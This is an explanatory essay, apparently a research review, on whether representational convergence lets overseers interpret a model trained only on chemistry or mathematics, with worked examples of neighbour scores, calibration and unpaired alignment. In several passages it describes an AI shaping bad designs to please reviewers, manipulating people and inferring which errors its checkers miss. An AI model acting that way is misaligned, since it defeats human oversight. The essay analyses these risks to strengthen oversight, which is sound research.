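# Do shared representations help overseers more than they help a restricted AI model?

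## Restricted models, overseers and the claim that shared representations favour the overseer

Neural networks, the programs behind most modern artificial intelligence, convert their inputs into lists of numbers before producing an output. Networks built separately by different groups, using different data, often arrange these numbers in similar ways. This similarity interests AI safety researchers because it may make networks easier to interpret. People have a better chance of understanding what goes on inside a model if it represents the world roughly as they do, or as a better-understood model does.

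A *restricted model* is an AI trained only on a limited domain, such as mathematics or chemistry, so that it does not learn about people. Some researchers favour such models because a system with no knowledge of human psychology should have trouble deceiving or manipulating anyone. The *overseer* is the group of people who use tools and other models to inspect the restricted model and decide how to use it. Similar representations might help the overseer read the restricted model, but they might also help the restricted model work out human concepts that nobody taught it.

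Shared representations could plausibly help the overseer more than the model, because the overseer can look at both sides while the model has only its own. No single published work seems to make the whole argument, so anyone assessing it has to piece it together from work that different authors wrote for different purposes.

### What it means for two models to share a representation

A *representation* is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input. A representation that is a single vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) is called an *embedding*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input in some domain. The useful information is in how close the vectors for different inputs are to each other, since the individual numbers usually mean little by themselves.

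A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose two chemistry models each give a molecule just two numbers:

| Molecule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Methanol | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Ethanol | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Benzene | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |

No entry for Model A matches the corresponding entry for Model B, but the inner products between molecules are the same in both models, because Model B's space is Model A's space after a quarter turn. The inner product of two molecules is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. It is 9 for methanol and ethanol, 2 for ethanol and benzene, and 0 for methanol and benzene. Huh and colleagues call the full set of these inner products a kernel, written K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, and measure how well two models agree by comparing their kernels. Two models share a representation, in the sense used here, to the extent that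 their kernels are alike.

Representations in real models match only roughly, so researchers need a score for how closely they match. In their main experiments, Huh and colleagues found each input's k nearest neighbours in each of two models, counted how many appeared in both sets, divided by k, and averaged over inputs. If k is 10 and the two sets share six neighbours on average, the score is 0.6.

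The same team also compared image models with text models. Because the two kinds of model cannot take the same inputs, the team used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. These are *paired data*, meaning items whose representation is known in both spaces. The team needed the pairs just to measure the similarity.

*Convergence* is the tendency of separately trained models to arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Huh and colleagues conjecture that models converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and as their data and tasks become more diverse. The amount of convergence found depends on how it is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that mainly the agreement about close neighbours remains after a correction for model size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting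 results to alignment criteria of different strengths.

Translating between two models with similar kernels also requires a map from one space to the other, in this case the quarter turn. Without it, a chemist who knows only Model A's vectors will not recognise (−1, 3) in Model B as ethanol, because Model A has nothing at that position. An *anchor*, a single known match between an item in one space and an item in the other, can do much to determine the map. If the chemist learns that (3, 1) and (−1, 3) stand for the same molecule, and can assume that the map is a pure rotation, that one anchor fixes the rotation and so identifies every other molecule. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and match imperfectly, so they generally require more anchors.

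A map can also be built without known matches. The three vectors in the toy case have different lengths (3, √10 and 2), and these lengths are the same in both models, so a chemist with both unlabelled lists could pair the vectors by length. Finding a map from the shapes of two spaces alone is called *unpaired alignment*. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using a method called vec2vec. With or without anchors, the builder of a map still needs points from both spaces, just as the chemist needs both lists, and a good part of the case for the overseer depends on this requirement.

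### Why anyone would build a model without knowledge of people

The standard argument for doing so comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason capably across many domains. Most safety research at the time assumed that such a system would learn what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant call anything learned in this way a human model and distinguish it from people's actual preferences. A system that predicts whether people will approve of a plan has learned a procedure for evaluating plans, but its evaluations can differ from what people would want on reflection.

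Their main worry is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of human approval. Suppose an AGI has designed a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time the designs look reasonable and come with sensible metrics and supporting arguments. If the AI has no model of human approval, the fact that a design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI does have such a model, the design may appeal to the judges partly because it fits their tastes and blind spots, and they have no independent measure of whether it is good.

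As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve nine in ten of the good ones and one in ten of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. Now suppose the system shapes its bad designs to please reviewers, so that they approve six in ten of those. The probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

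Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They compare the problem to an exam in which a student who studies past papers instead of the material gets a mark that reflects skill at passing the exam rather than knowledge of the material.

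They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. If developers reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until it stops producing them, the whole process drifts towards outputs that the developers fail to catch. They expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not throughout its operation. The same concern applies to oversight in general, since an overseer who reads a restricted model's internals and retrains it until the readings look fine is feeding human judgement back into the model.

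Kumar and Garrabrant's second group of reasons concerns mistakes in building the system. If a bug leaves an AI pursuing the wrong goal without limit, they would rather it were an abstract goal like puzzle solving than one tied to human preferences, where an error as small as a flipped sign could produce the worst outcomes. They also worry about manipulation. A good psychological model would help a system predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react, and they think a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict people might develop agent-like parts, though they think it only slightly more likely to do so than other systems.

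The approach has considerable drawbacks, which Kumar and Garrabrant list. It is unclear how to specify a useful task without any reference to what people want. Even a perfect theorem prover would not obviously lead to a better future. Modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many jobs, and seemingly neutral tasks reveal a little about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim to have settled the matter and present no experiment, but they give a plausible account of why checking a system is more valuable when the system knows nothing about the checker.

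Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a specific design called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for examining what a network computes internally) to make sure that it was processing nothing beyond those problems. The idea of pairing restriction with inspection therefore dates back to at least 2020. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits, chiefly that an AI without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to trick its developers.

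Hubinger thinks the best-performing STEM AIs, if trained far enough, would probably have goals that conflict with people's. Keeping the model's own computation inside the sandbox is not sufficient, because a model that reasons only about permitted topics could still create other models that reason about forbidden ones. Hubinger suggests that developers could try to stop the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such search is myopic, meaning that it ignores the longer-run consequences of an output. Hubinger hopes either condition would be easier to enforce in a model that does not represent people, since modelling agents may make a network more like an agent itself.

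The restriction also makes the model less useful. A STEM AI might work on protein folding or develop nanotechnology, with enormous economic returns, but it could not help align other AI systems with people, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. Hubinger worries that it could speed up technological progress, including the development of more advanced AI, without making that AI any safer.

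Milder kinds of restriction are part of current safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats limiting a system's generality as one way to avoid hazardous capabilities, and gives protein folding as an example of high ability in a narrow domain. Its methods include curating the training data and suppressing particular knowledge after training. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes a study called *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers removed stand-ins for dangerous information from a language model's training data. The resulting models were less able to produce harmful material, did about as well on most other tasks, and had safeguards that were harder to tamper with. This is encouraging for efforts to control what a model knows through its data, but the researchers filtered out a single topic, and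 the models still learned from text that people wrote. A restricted model has to do without people altogether, which leaves a much larger gap in its knowledge and one that is harder to maintain.

### A chemistry model and its overseers

Suppose a developer trains a model only on the positions of atoms in molecules and materials, the forces between those atoms, and the energies of whole structures. The training data contains no text. The model's overseers have language models trained on ordinary human text. They also have chemistry databases that record what people have written about each compound, such as its name, its uses and whether it is poisonous.

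A *reference model* is trained on human data, and the overseer uses it to interpret the restricted model. Here, the team's language models are the reference models. Their embeddings form a *human-side space*, a set of representations learned from human language or behaviour, to which another space could be matched. The team also has *white-box access* to the chemistry model, which means it can read and change the model's weights and internal activity as well as send inputs and collect outputs.

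People have already built models much like the one in the example, though for simulation rather than safety. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read molecules as strings of text in a notation called SMILES, while others take three-dimensional coordinates and predict forces and energies. The study compared many models' last-hidden-layer embeddings of the same structures and found substantial agreement, even between models that read strings and models that read coordinates. General-purpose language models given SMILES strings also aligned with the specialist models of molecules.

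This helps the overseers in the example in two ways. Their reference models already arrange molecules somewhat as the chemistry model does, and the overseers can get pairs with almost no effort. One of the study's collections, a set of small molecules known as QM9, holds each molecule both as a string and as coordinates. The overseers can give the string to the language model and the coordinates to the chemistry model, and use each molecule as an anchor.

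According to Edamadaka and colleagues, the models agree because they receive nearly the same information about the same molecules. A string does not record a molecule's exact shape, but it carries roughly the same information as a diagram of atoms and bonds, and the shapes in QM9 vary so little that the diagram captures most of what matters. The agreement is therefore likely to stop where the models receive different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit on their own hypothesis. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so different senses may never lead to identical representations. The chemistry model receives no information about people, so its agreement with a language model about alcohols gives no reason to expect agreement about embarrassment or trust.

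Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for the overseers themselves. On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models in the study collapsed onto representations that carried little information. A translation that works well for familiar compounds might fail on a very different one, which is probably when the overseers would most want to know what the model has computed.

### The argument in five steps

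With the terms in place, the case for the overseer runs as follows.

1. The restricted model's representation space and the human-side space share structure.
2. Using that structure requires a map between the two spaces.
3. The overseer has what it takes to build the map: white-box access to the restricted model, reference models trained on human data, and paired data that link the two.
4. The isolated model has no human-side space to match against its own, and no anchor.
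5. So the overseer gains more from the shared structure than the restricted model does.

The general form of Premise 1 comes from Huh and colleagues, and Edamadaka and colleagues support it for molecules. Premise 2 nearly follows from the definitions, as the quarter turn in the toy case shows. Premise 3 extends Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, which already includes transparency tools but does not depend on the restricted model having anything in common with other models. The addition of reference models and pairs is an inference from the later work on convergence. Kumar and Garrabrant recommend ignorance, which Premise 4 restates as a lack of materials for a map. The conclusion is also an inference and does not appear in any of these works.

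The best support for premise 4 comes from research on how much information embeddings reveal. Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who has stolen a database of text embeddings but does not have the documents, cannot query the model that produced the vectors, and has no matched pairs. This is similar to the restricted model's situation, except that the attacker has a second encoder (a model that turns text into embeddings), can query it at will, and knows that the hidden documents are text in a particular language. Unpaired alignment removes the need for anchors but still requires a second embedding space, which the chemistry model lacks as long as its isolation holds.

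The argument depends heavily on that last condition. A model that reads its overseers' messages, or can search the internet, has human-side data and no longer fits premise 4. Even without such channels, data that are not about people can contain traces of them, in choices of notation, units or problems. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of optimism about convergence, makes a broader objection: models may be converging on the world as people measure it, because protein structures and satellite images come from instruments that people designed and pointed at things they found interesting. If that is right, premises 1 and 4 are in tension, since some of the structure that makes the chemistry model readable would be there because people had shaped its data.

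Premise 1 is also ambiguous, because the two spaces might share structure about molecules but none about people. The overseer would then have a good translation of the model's chemistry, while the model, even if it were given the map, would learn only how people classify compounds. This asymmetry would be real, but it would come from the subject matter rather than from who holds which tools. The harder case is a model whose internal structure does bear on people, either because of traces or because it has learned something general about agents. In that case, the asymmetry depends on premises 3 and 4.

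### What "gains more" can mean

The conclusion does not distinguish between three comparisons. One concerns who can build the map at all. If premises 3 and 4 both hold without qualification, the overseer can build it and the model cannot.

Another comparison is which party needs less data. It becomes the relevant one as soon as premise 4 weakens from "no human-side data" to "very little". Suppose the chemistry model's training set happened to include a few thousand hazard labels. The question would then be how far the model could get with them compared with overseers who can produce as many pairs as they like. With enough pairs, the overseers could fit a map between two quite dissimilar spaces, though it might work poorly on new items. Similar structure reduces the number of pairs needed, so it helps most the party that is short of them, which is the restricted model. An overseer with abundant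 pairs could remain far ahead in absolute terms even if convergence improved the model's position more.

The third comparison is whose use of the map matters more, which no alignment score can measure. The overseers might learn to read thousands of features in the chemistry model, nearly all of them about bonds and energies, and be only modestly reassured. The model might infer only that something checks its outputs and tends to miss a certain kind of error. On Kumar and Garrabrant's account, that one inference could undo much of the audit's value, though the model would also need some tendency to exploit what it had inferred and a way to do so. A single successful reading could also be very valuable to the overseers if it showed that the model had begun to represent its checkers, because they could then stop using the model.

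So even if the overseer can build a far better map from far more data, the restricted model's crude map could still have greater consequences. The five steps do not rule this out. The strongest form of the conclusion also requires a claim about stakes, and that claim depends on what the model does with its outputs and how much the overseers rely on their readings.

### Aid to interpretability or leak of information

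People who write about shared representations tend to stress either the hopeful case or the worrying one. The hopeful case draws on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is associated with the researcher John Wentworth. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, explains it with the example of a wheel. Describing all the wheel's atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but its shape, its rotation and a few other properties are enough to predict how it affects things elsewhere. The hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised in this way, that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that ordinary human concepts are roughly those summaries. If so, the site concludes, there is no fundamental barrier to interpreting even a superintelligent system. It also says that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, and that there are no data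 for generally superhuman systems.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that interpreters would gain a faithful map between structures inside a network and the things in the world that people have concepts for. This is the same map as the overseer's. The paper describes it as the source of most of the value for alignment, and describes reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit as the conceptually easy part.

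*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives this hope some mathematical support. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities a model infers but never observes. It proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's latents must be a function of the other's. The standard illustration is a biased die. Suppose Alice explains a long series of rolls by the die's bias, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. The bias accounts for everything the first hundred rolls reveal about the next hundred, and Alice can estimate it well from either batch. If some pattern of activity in Bob's network also has both properties, then the pattern and the bias can each be computed from the other, at least approximately. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world about which the two agents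 make the same predictions. A chemistry model and its overseers make matching predictions only about chemistry, so the guarantee does not extend to their latents about people.

The same similarity can also leak information. In their work on embedding translation, Jha and colleagues warn that an adversary who obtains only a database of vectors can extract sensitive information about the documents behind them. That adversary also has a working encoder and knowledge of human language. In the chemistry example, the overseers are in the adversary's position, and the model is the party whose vectors have been obtained. The roles would reverse only if the chemistry model somehow obtained human-side embeddings.

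*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) suggests that developers might want an AI whose concepts cover only fundamental physics, to make it harder for the AI to model human psychology and manipulate people. It also suggests that natural abstractions, if they exist, could make it easy to get chosen concepts into a model. These suggestions are in tension. If almost any learner picks up the concept of a person from modest evidence, overseers can more easily find that concept inside a model, but developers will find it harder to keep out. Whether they can keep it out depends on how much evidence about people reaches the model.

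The next sections test premise 1 against measurements of how much models agree, premise 2 against theory and matching experiments, premise 3 against work on reading and changing models' internals, and premise 4 against what a model could infer from traces. They then examine how well the conclusion holds as traces and capability grow.

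## How far the representations of different models agree

The case for the overseer begins with premise 1, that the restricted model's representation space and the human-side space share structure. Researchers have measured agreement between models many times since 2024. The amount of agreement they find depends on how they correct for model size, how finely they compare the models, and which inputs they use.

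### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues conjectured that the representations of different models are converging, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Earlier work had hinted at it. In 2015, for instance, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another with a simple learned map, and the combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the models that could do more tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with image models.

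Different models may have similar representations for several reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a model that must do many tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world made of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and each picture or description belongs to exactly one event. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best such learner makes the inner product of two embeddings equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

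K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a and b each have probability 0.1, they would occur together by chance with probability 0.01. If the actual probability is 0.04, the formula gives log 4, or about 1.4. Pictures and descriptions correspond one to one with the same events, so they have the same co-occurrence statistics. A learner that sees only pictures therefore learns the same kernel as one that sees only descriptions.

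Real photographs and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues suggest that each model's capacity and the mutual information between the models' inputs limit how far real models can agree. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, also doubt that the derivation describes practical models. An embedding with a few thousand dimensions can reproduce a co-occurrence table for billions of items only if the table has a very special form, and they know of no evidence that it has this form.

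Huh and colleagues also note that their argument covers only systems that have to do well at many tasks. A special-purpose system might find shortcuts that work in its own domain but have little to do with reality elsewhere. A restricted model is special-purpose by design, so the general hypothesis gives only weak support to premise 1, and direct evidence from narrow models matters more.

### A worked example of the neighbour score

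Most of the evidence uses the score for shared neighbours introduced earlier, known as the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For n items, with S_A(i) and S_B(i) as the neighbour sets of item i in the two models, it is

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

Suppose two chemistry models each place five molecules along a line, and k is 2.

| Molecule | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
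|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 0 | 0 | ethanol, propanol | ethanol, propanol | 2 |
| Ethanol | 1 | 4 | methanol, propanol | propanol, toluene | 1 |
| Propanol | 3 | 5 | ethanol, methanol | ethanol, toluene | 1 |
| Benzene | 7 | 11 | toluene, propanol | toluene, propanol | 2 |
| Toluene | 8 | 7 | benzene, propanol | propanol, ethanol | 1 |

The models share 7 of a possible 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4, or 0.5. Of the 120 ways to match Model A's five molecules with Model B's, more than a tenth give a score of 0.7 or higher, so the example is no evidence that the models agree.

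Chance is less of a problem with larger collections. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures and set k to 10, which puts the chance level at about 0.01. They compared every layer of the image model with every layer of the language model and kept the highest score. The best result was 0.16, about sixteen times chance but far below 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

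### Correcting for the size of the models

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' entire tables of inner products and gives 1 for a perfect match. It is a global measure, which means it counts similarities between unrelated items as well as between close neighbours. Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA. They preferred the neighbour score partly because it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar unrelated items are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

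Gröger and colleagues showed that scores like CKA can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Part of the reason is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. With many dimensions and few items, some directions in one space will line up with directions in the other by chance. For independent random data with widths d₁ and d₂, they proved that the expected squared size of the apparent relationship is d₁d₂/(n − 1) rather than zero, where n is the number of items. The neighbour score almost entirely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on n and the number of neighbours, k.

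Depth also inflates scores when a study reports only the highest one. Comparing each layer of a 24-layer model with each layer of a 32-layer model gives 768 scores, and the highest is partly due to chance. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which increases this effect.

Their remedy, called null calibration, is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and then to repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

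calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the original score. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. The 0.7 in the five-molecule example becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More able language models agreed more with the image models about which items were neighbours, but they did not agree about how far apart those neighbours were.

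Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for this odd combination. They treat an embedding as roughly a sum of vectors, one for each attribute of the object, such as being red or being an animal. If two models recognise the same attributes but weight them differently, objects that share many attributes will be close together in both models, but the exact distances will differ. They tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an embedding as a few active features from a large dictionary. The sparse versions usually agreed better than the original embeddings, especially between image and text models.

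Researchers still dispute whether models converge globally. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level of that maximum rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. In one family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about which items are near each other from agreement about exact distances, and examines both at local and global scale. Its global test of which items are near each other compares spanning trees, which link all the items with the shortest possible total length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links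 shared by two models' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test adds less evidence of global agreement than it seems to. For now, agreement about neighbours is the safest basis for an overseer to use.

### Coarse and fine agreement

How close a "near neighbour" is depends on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1 per cent of the total. The best match for a photograph of a car might be some other vehicle because there is nothing closer, and an image model and a language model could easily agree on it. With millions of pictures, the image model may find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same make of car. The two sets of neighbours would then differ, even though both are sensible.

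Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. With k = 10, the score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models with the same type of input kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collections grew in the same way, so the metric alone does not explain the drop.

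When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1 per cent of the items as the collection grew, agreement between the image and language models held steady. At 15 million items, however, 1 per cent is 150,000 neighbours. The "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is local only in this loose sense, since they used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues point out that a larger collection with the same number of neighbours compares the models over shorter distances. This is a stricter test, and two models that agree over longer distances can fail it.

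Koepke and colleagues also added detailed captions to photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They used a measure that compares how two models rank all the distances between items. On this measure, agreement between image and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between image models. On CKA, a measure that a few broad directions dominate, it was 83 to 92 per cent. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the text cannot fully explain why image and language models agree less.

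One of their results fits less well with the division into coarse agreement and fine disagreement. Within a single ImageNet class, where the distinctions are finest, agreement between the two kinds of model reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between image models, a smaller shortfall than for the ranking as a whole. The division is a useful summary, but it probably does not hold at every level of detail.

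It is also unsettled whether agreement still rises as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend on reasoning benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think the captions partly explain this. With long, careful captions written by people, the correlation between language models' general knowledge and their agreement with an image model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the noisy Wikipedia captions. Cutting the careful captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so quality seems to matter more than length. The better captions also raised the agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models with the same type of input. These tests used 1,024 items, so they too measure coarse agreement.

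Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between agreement with the image model and skill at grade-school mathematics. So a model trained only on mathematics might become much more capable without its representations getting any closer to those of everyday concepts. They also found that agreement was strongest in the later layers but never in the final one, and that about 100 dimensions captured most of it. Overseers who compared only the final layers of two models could miss much of what the models share.

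### Shared inputs and different reasoning

An overseer wants to know both how a model encodes its inputs and what it will do with them. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct. The models encoded the problems in similar ways and then did different things with them. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it.

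These CKA scores are uncalibrated and come from a modest number of problems. Gröger and colleagues would expect inflated scores under those conditions, so the high figure may well be too high. Width is less likely to explain the drop, because a language model's early and late layers normally have the same width.

Usama and Chang also compared untrained models. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, while pairs of trained models averaged 0.612. The neighbour score was also higher for untrained pairs, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Networks with similar designs apparently process the same text in similar ways from the start, and training then makes them less similar. A high score between a restricted model and a reference model could therefore reflect similar designs and be only weak evidence of shared knowledge. Overseers should compare any such score with the score for untrained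 copies of the same models.

Models can also have similar representations when they fail. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that most of the models got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody seems to have tested it on other formal subjects. If it is right, a restricted model for mathematics would be easier than most to understand by comparing it with other competent models, at least in how it does mathematics.

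Even information that models share may have little effect on what they do. A classifier trained to predict when one model answers correctly was 66 per cent accurate on other models, against 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of the representation changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers, depending on the test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similar kernels cannot settle what an internal state is about, because the same state may correlate with many things.

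### Evidence from scientific models

The models that Edamadaka and colleagues studied are the closest available match to a restricted model, because most of them learned only from scientific data. The study's main measure is a version of CKA that counts only items that are close neighbours in both models. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, like the neighbour score, still showed its trend after calibration.

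Among the materials models, the more accurately a model predicted the energies of structures, the more its representation resembled that of the best model in the group. This partly answers the worry that special-purpose systems would find their own shortcuts. Agreement between models that read molecules as strings and models that read coordinates was lower than agreement within either type, but higher than the best figures Edamadaka and colleagues knew of for image and language models. General-purpose language models agreed with the coordinate models about as well as the specialist string models did. For small molecules, these results are fairly direct evidence that premise 1 holds for the chemistry model and its overseers.

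The MACE-OFF family of models was an exception. These models were trained on a single collection of small molecules and predicted their energies well, but their representations bore little resemblance to those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think the models learned a solution that works for those molecules and transfers poorly to others. A restricted model with very narrow training data could also do its job well while comparisons with other models reveal little about it.

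On familiar materials, models of different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models of the same design trained on different data. This makes things harder for the overseer, because restricting a model means choosing training data unlike other models' data. The more thorough the restriction, the less reason the overseer has to expect the model to resemble a reference model outside the subject the two models share.

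On unfamiliar structures the pattern reversed, and models grouped according to their design. Their representations also collapsed into uninformative ones, which made the models look more alike on global measures than they had on familiar structures. An overseer who saw only the score might mistake this for good news, because the score doesn't show that the models were missing the same things. Agreement on strange inputs therefore needs a separate check that the representations still carry useful information.

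Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Bangachev and colleagues found that agreement between language models and text embedding models on common English words declined as the words became less frequent. The pattern fitted an error proportional to one over the square root of frequency, so a word that appears a hundredth as often would have about ten times the error. If a restricted model's data contained a few traces of people, whatever the model learned from those traces would probably be among its noisiest representations, which would make it less useful to the model but also harder for overseers to find.

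### What each side can do with coarse agreement

Coarse agreement should be enough for overseers to label broad topics. They might tell which of the chemistry model's internal patterns concern alcohols and which concern metals, and notice a group of patterns that matches nothing in chemistry. They could not expect coarse agreement to separate "reacts violently" from "people consider this dangerous", since many compounds fit both descriptions. To make distinctions like that, they would need labelled examples or experiments on the model itself.

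The restricted model would face the same limit if it obtained human-side embeddings. It might be able to tell the embeddings that concerned materials from the rest, but coarse agreement would not be enough for it to distinguish trust from approval or work out which errors a tired reviewer tends to miss. The mass transit example depends on this finer knowledge, because a misleading design has to exploit particular blind spots. This is an extrapolation from experiments on pictures, captions and molecules, none of which measured human concepts in a model kept from learning about people.

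The overseers have a further advantage because all of these scores require paired inputs. Null calibration requires them too, because it involves shuffling a known pairing. The overseers can run the same molecules through both models, compute a calibrated score, and repeat the test with more unusual molecules until the agreement breaks down. This shows them roughly where they can trust a translation.

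The restricted model has only its own representations to work with. If it obtained human-side embeddings, unpaired alignment might still give it a map between the two, but it could not directly check the map's accuracy. It would have to act on the map and learn from how people responded, if their responses reached it.

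## What structure alone can and cannot match

According to premise 2, the structure two models share is useless without a map between their spaces. Sometimes the shapes of the spaces are enough to determine the map, but sometimes several maps fit, and choosing between them requires a known match.

### The matching problem

Suppose two models have processed the same items, but nobody knows which vector in the first model goes with which vector in the second. Each model still has a table of distances, with one entry for every pair of its vectors. Let D¹(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in the first model, and let D² be the same kind of table for the second. A matching π assigns each item in the first table to a different item in the second. Its cost is the summed squared difference between the two tables, taken over all pairs:

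L(π) = Σ (D¹(i, j) − D²(π(i), π(j)))²

In its simplest form, unpaired alignment means finding the matching with the lowest cost.

Suppose three items form a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 3 in both models. The short side joins P and Q in the first model and X and Y in the second, and the third corners are R and Z respectively. Of the six possible matchings, four pair the short side with a long one and have a total distance error of 2. The other two match R with Z and have no error, and they differ only in whether P is matched with X or Y. A single anchor at an end of the short side, such as P with X, is enough to distinguish them. Anchoring R to Z would add nothing, because the distances already fix that match.

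If one of the long sides is changed to 3.5 in both models, P is 3 from R and Q is 3.5 from R, and likewise for X and Y. The correct matching still has zero mismatch, but swapping P and Q now gives a mismatch of 0.5. This breaks the tie, so the correct matching can be found without an anchor.

Measurement error can make the search return the wrong matching. If the second model's two long sides are measured as 3.3 and 3.2 instead of 3 and 3.5, the squared differences add up to 0.18 for the correct matching and 0.08 for the swapped one. The search then picks the swapped matching, which looks like the better fit because its total is lower.

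### Symmetries and anchors

A *symmetry* of a distance table is a relabelling σ of its items that leaves every distance unchanged, so that D(σ(i), σ(j)) = D(i, j) for all i and j. A table's symmetries make up its *symmetry group*, which always includes the trivial relabelling that moves nothing. The triangle with sides 2, 3 and 3 has two symmetries, and the one with sides 2, 3 and 3.5 has only the trivial one.

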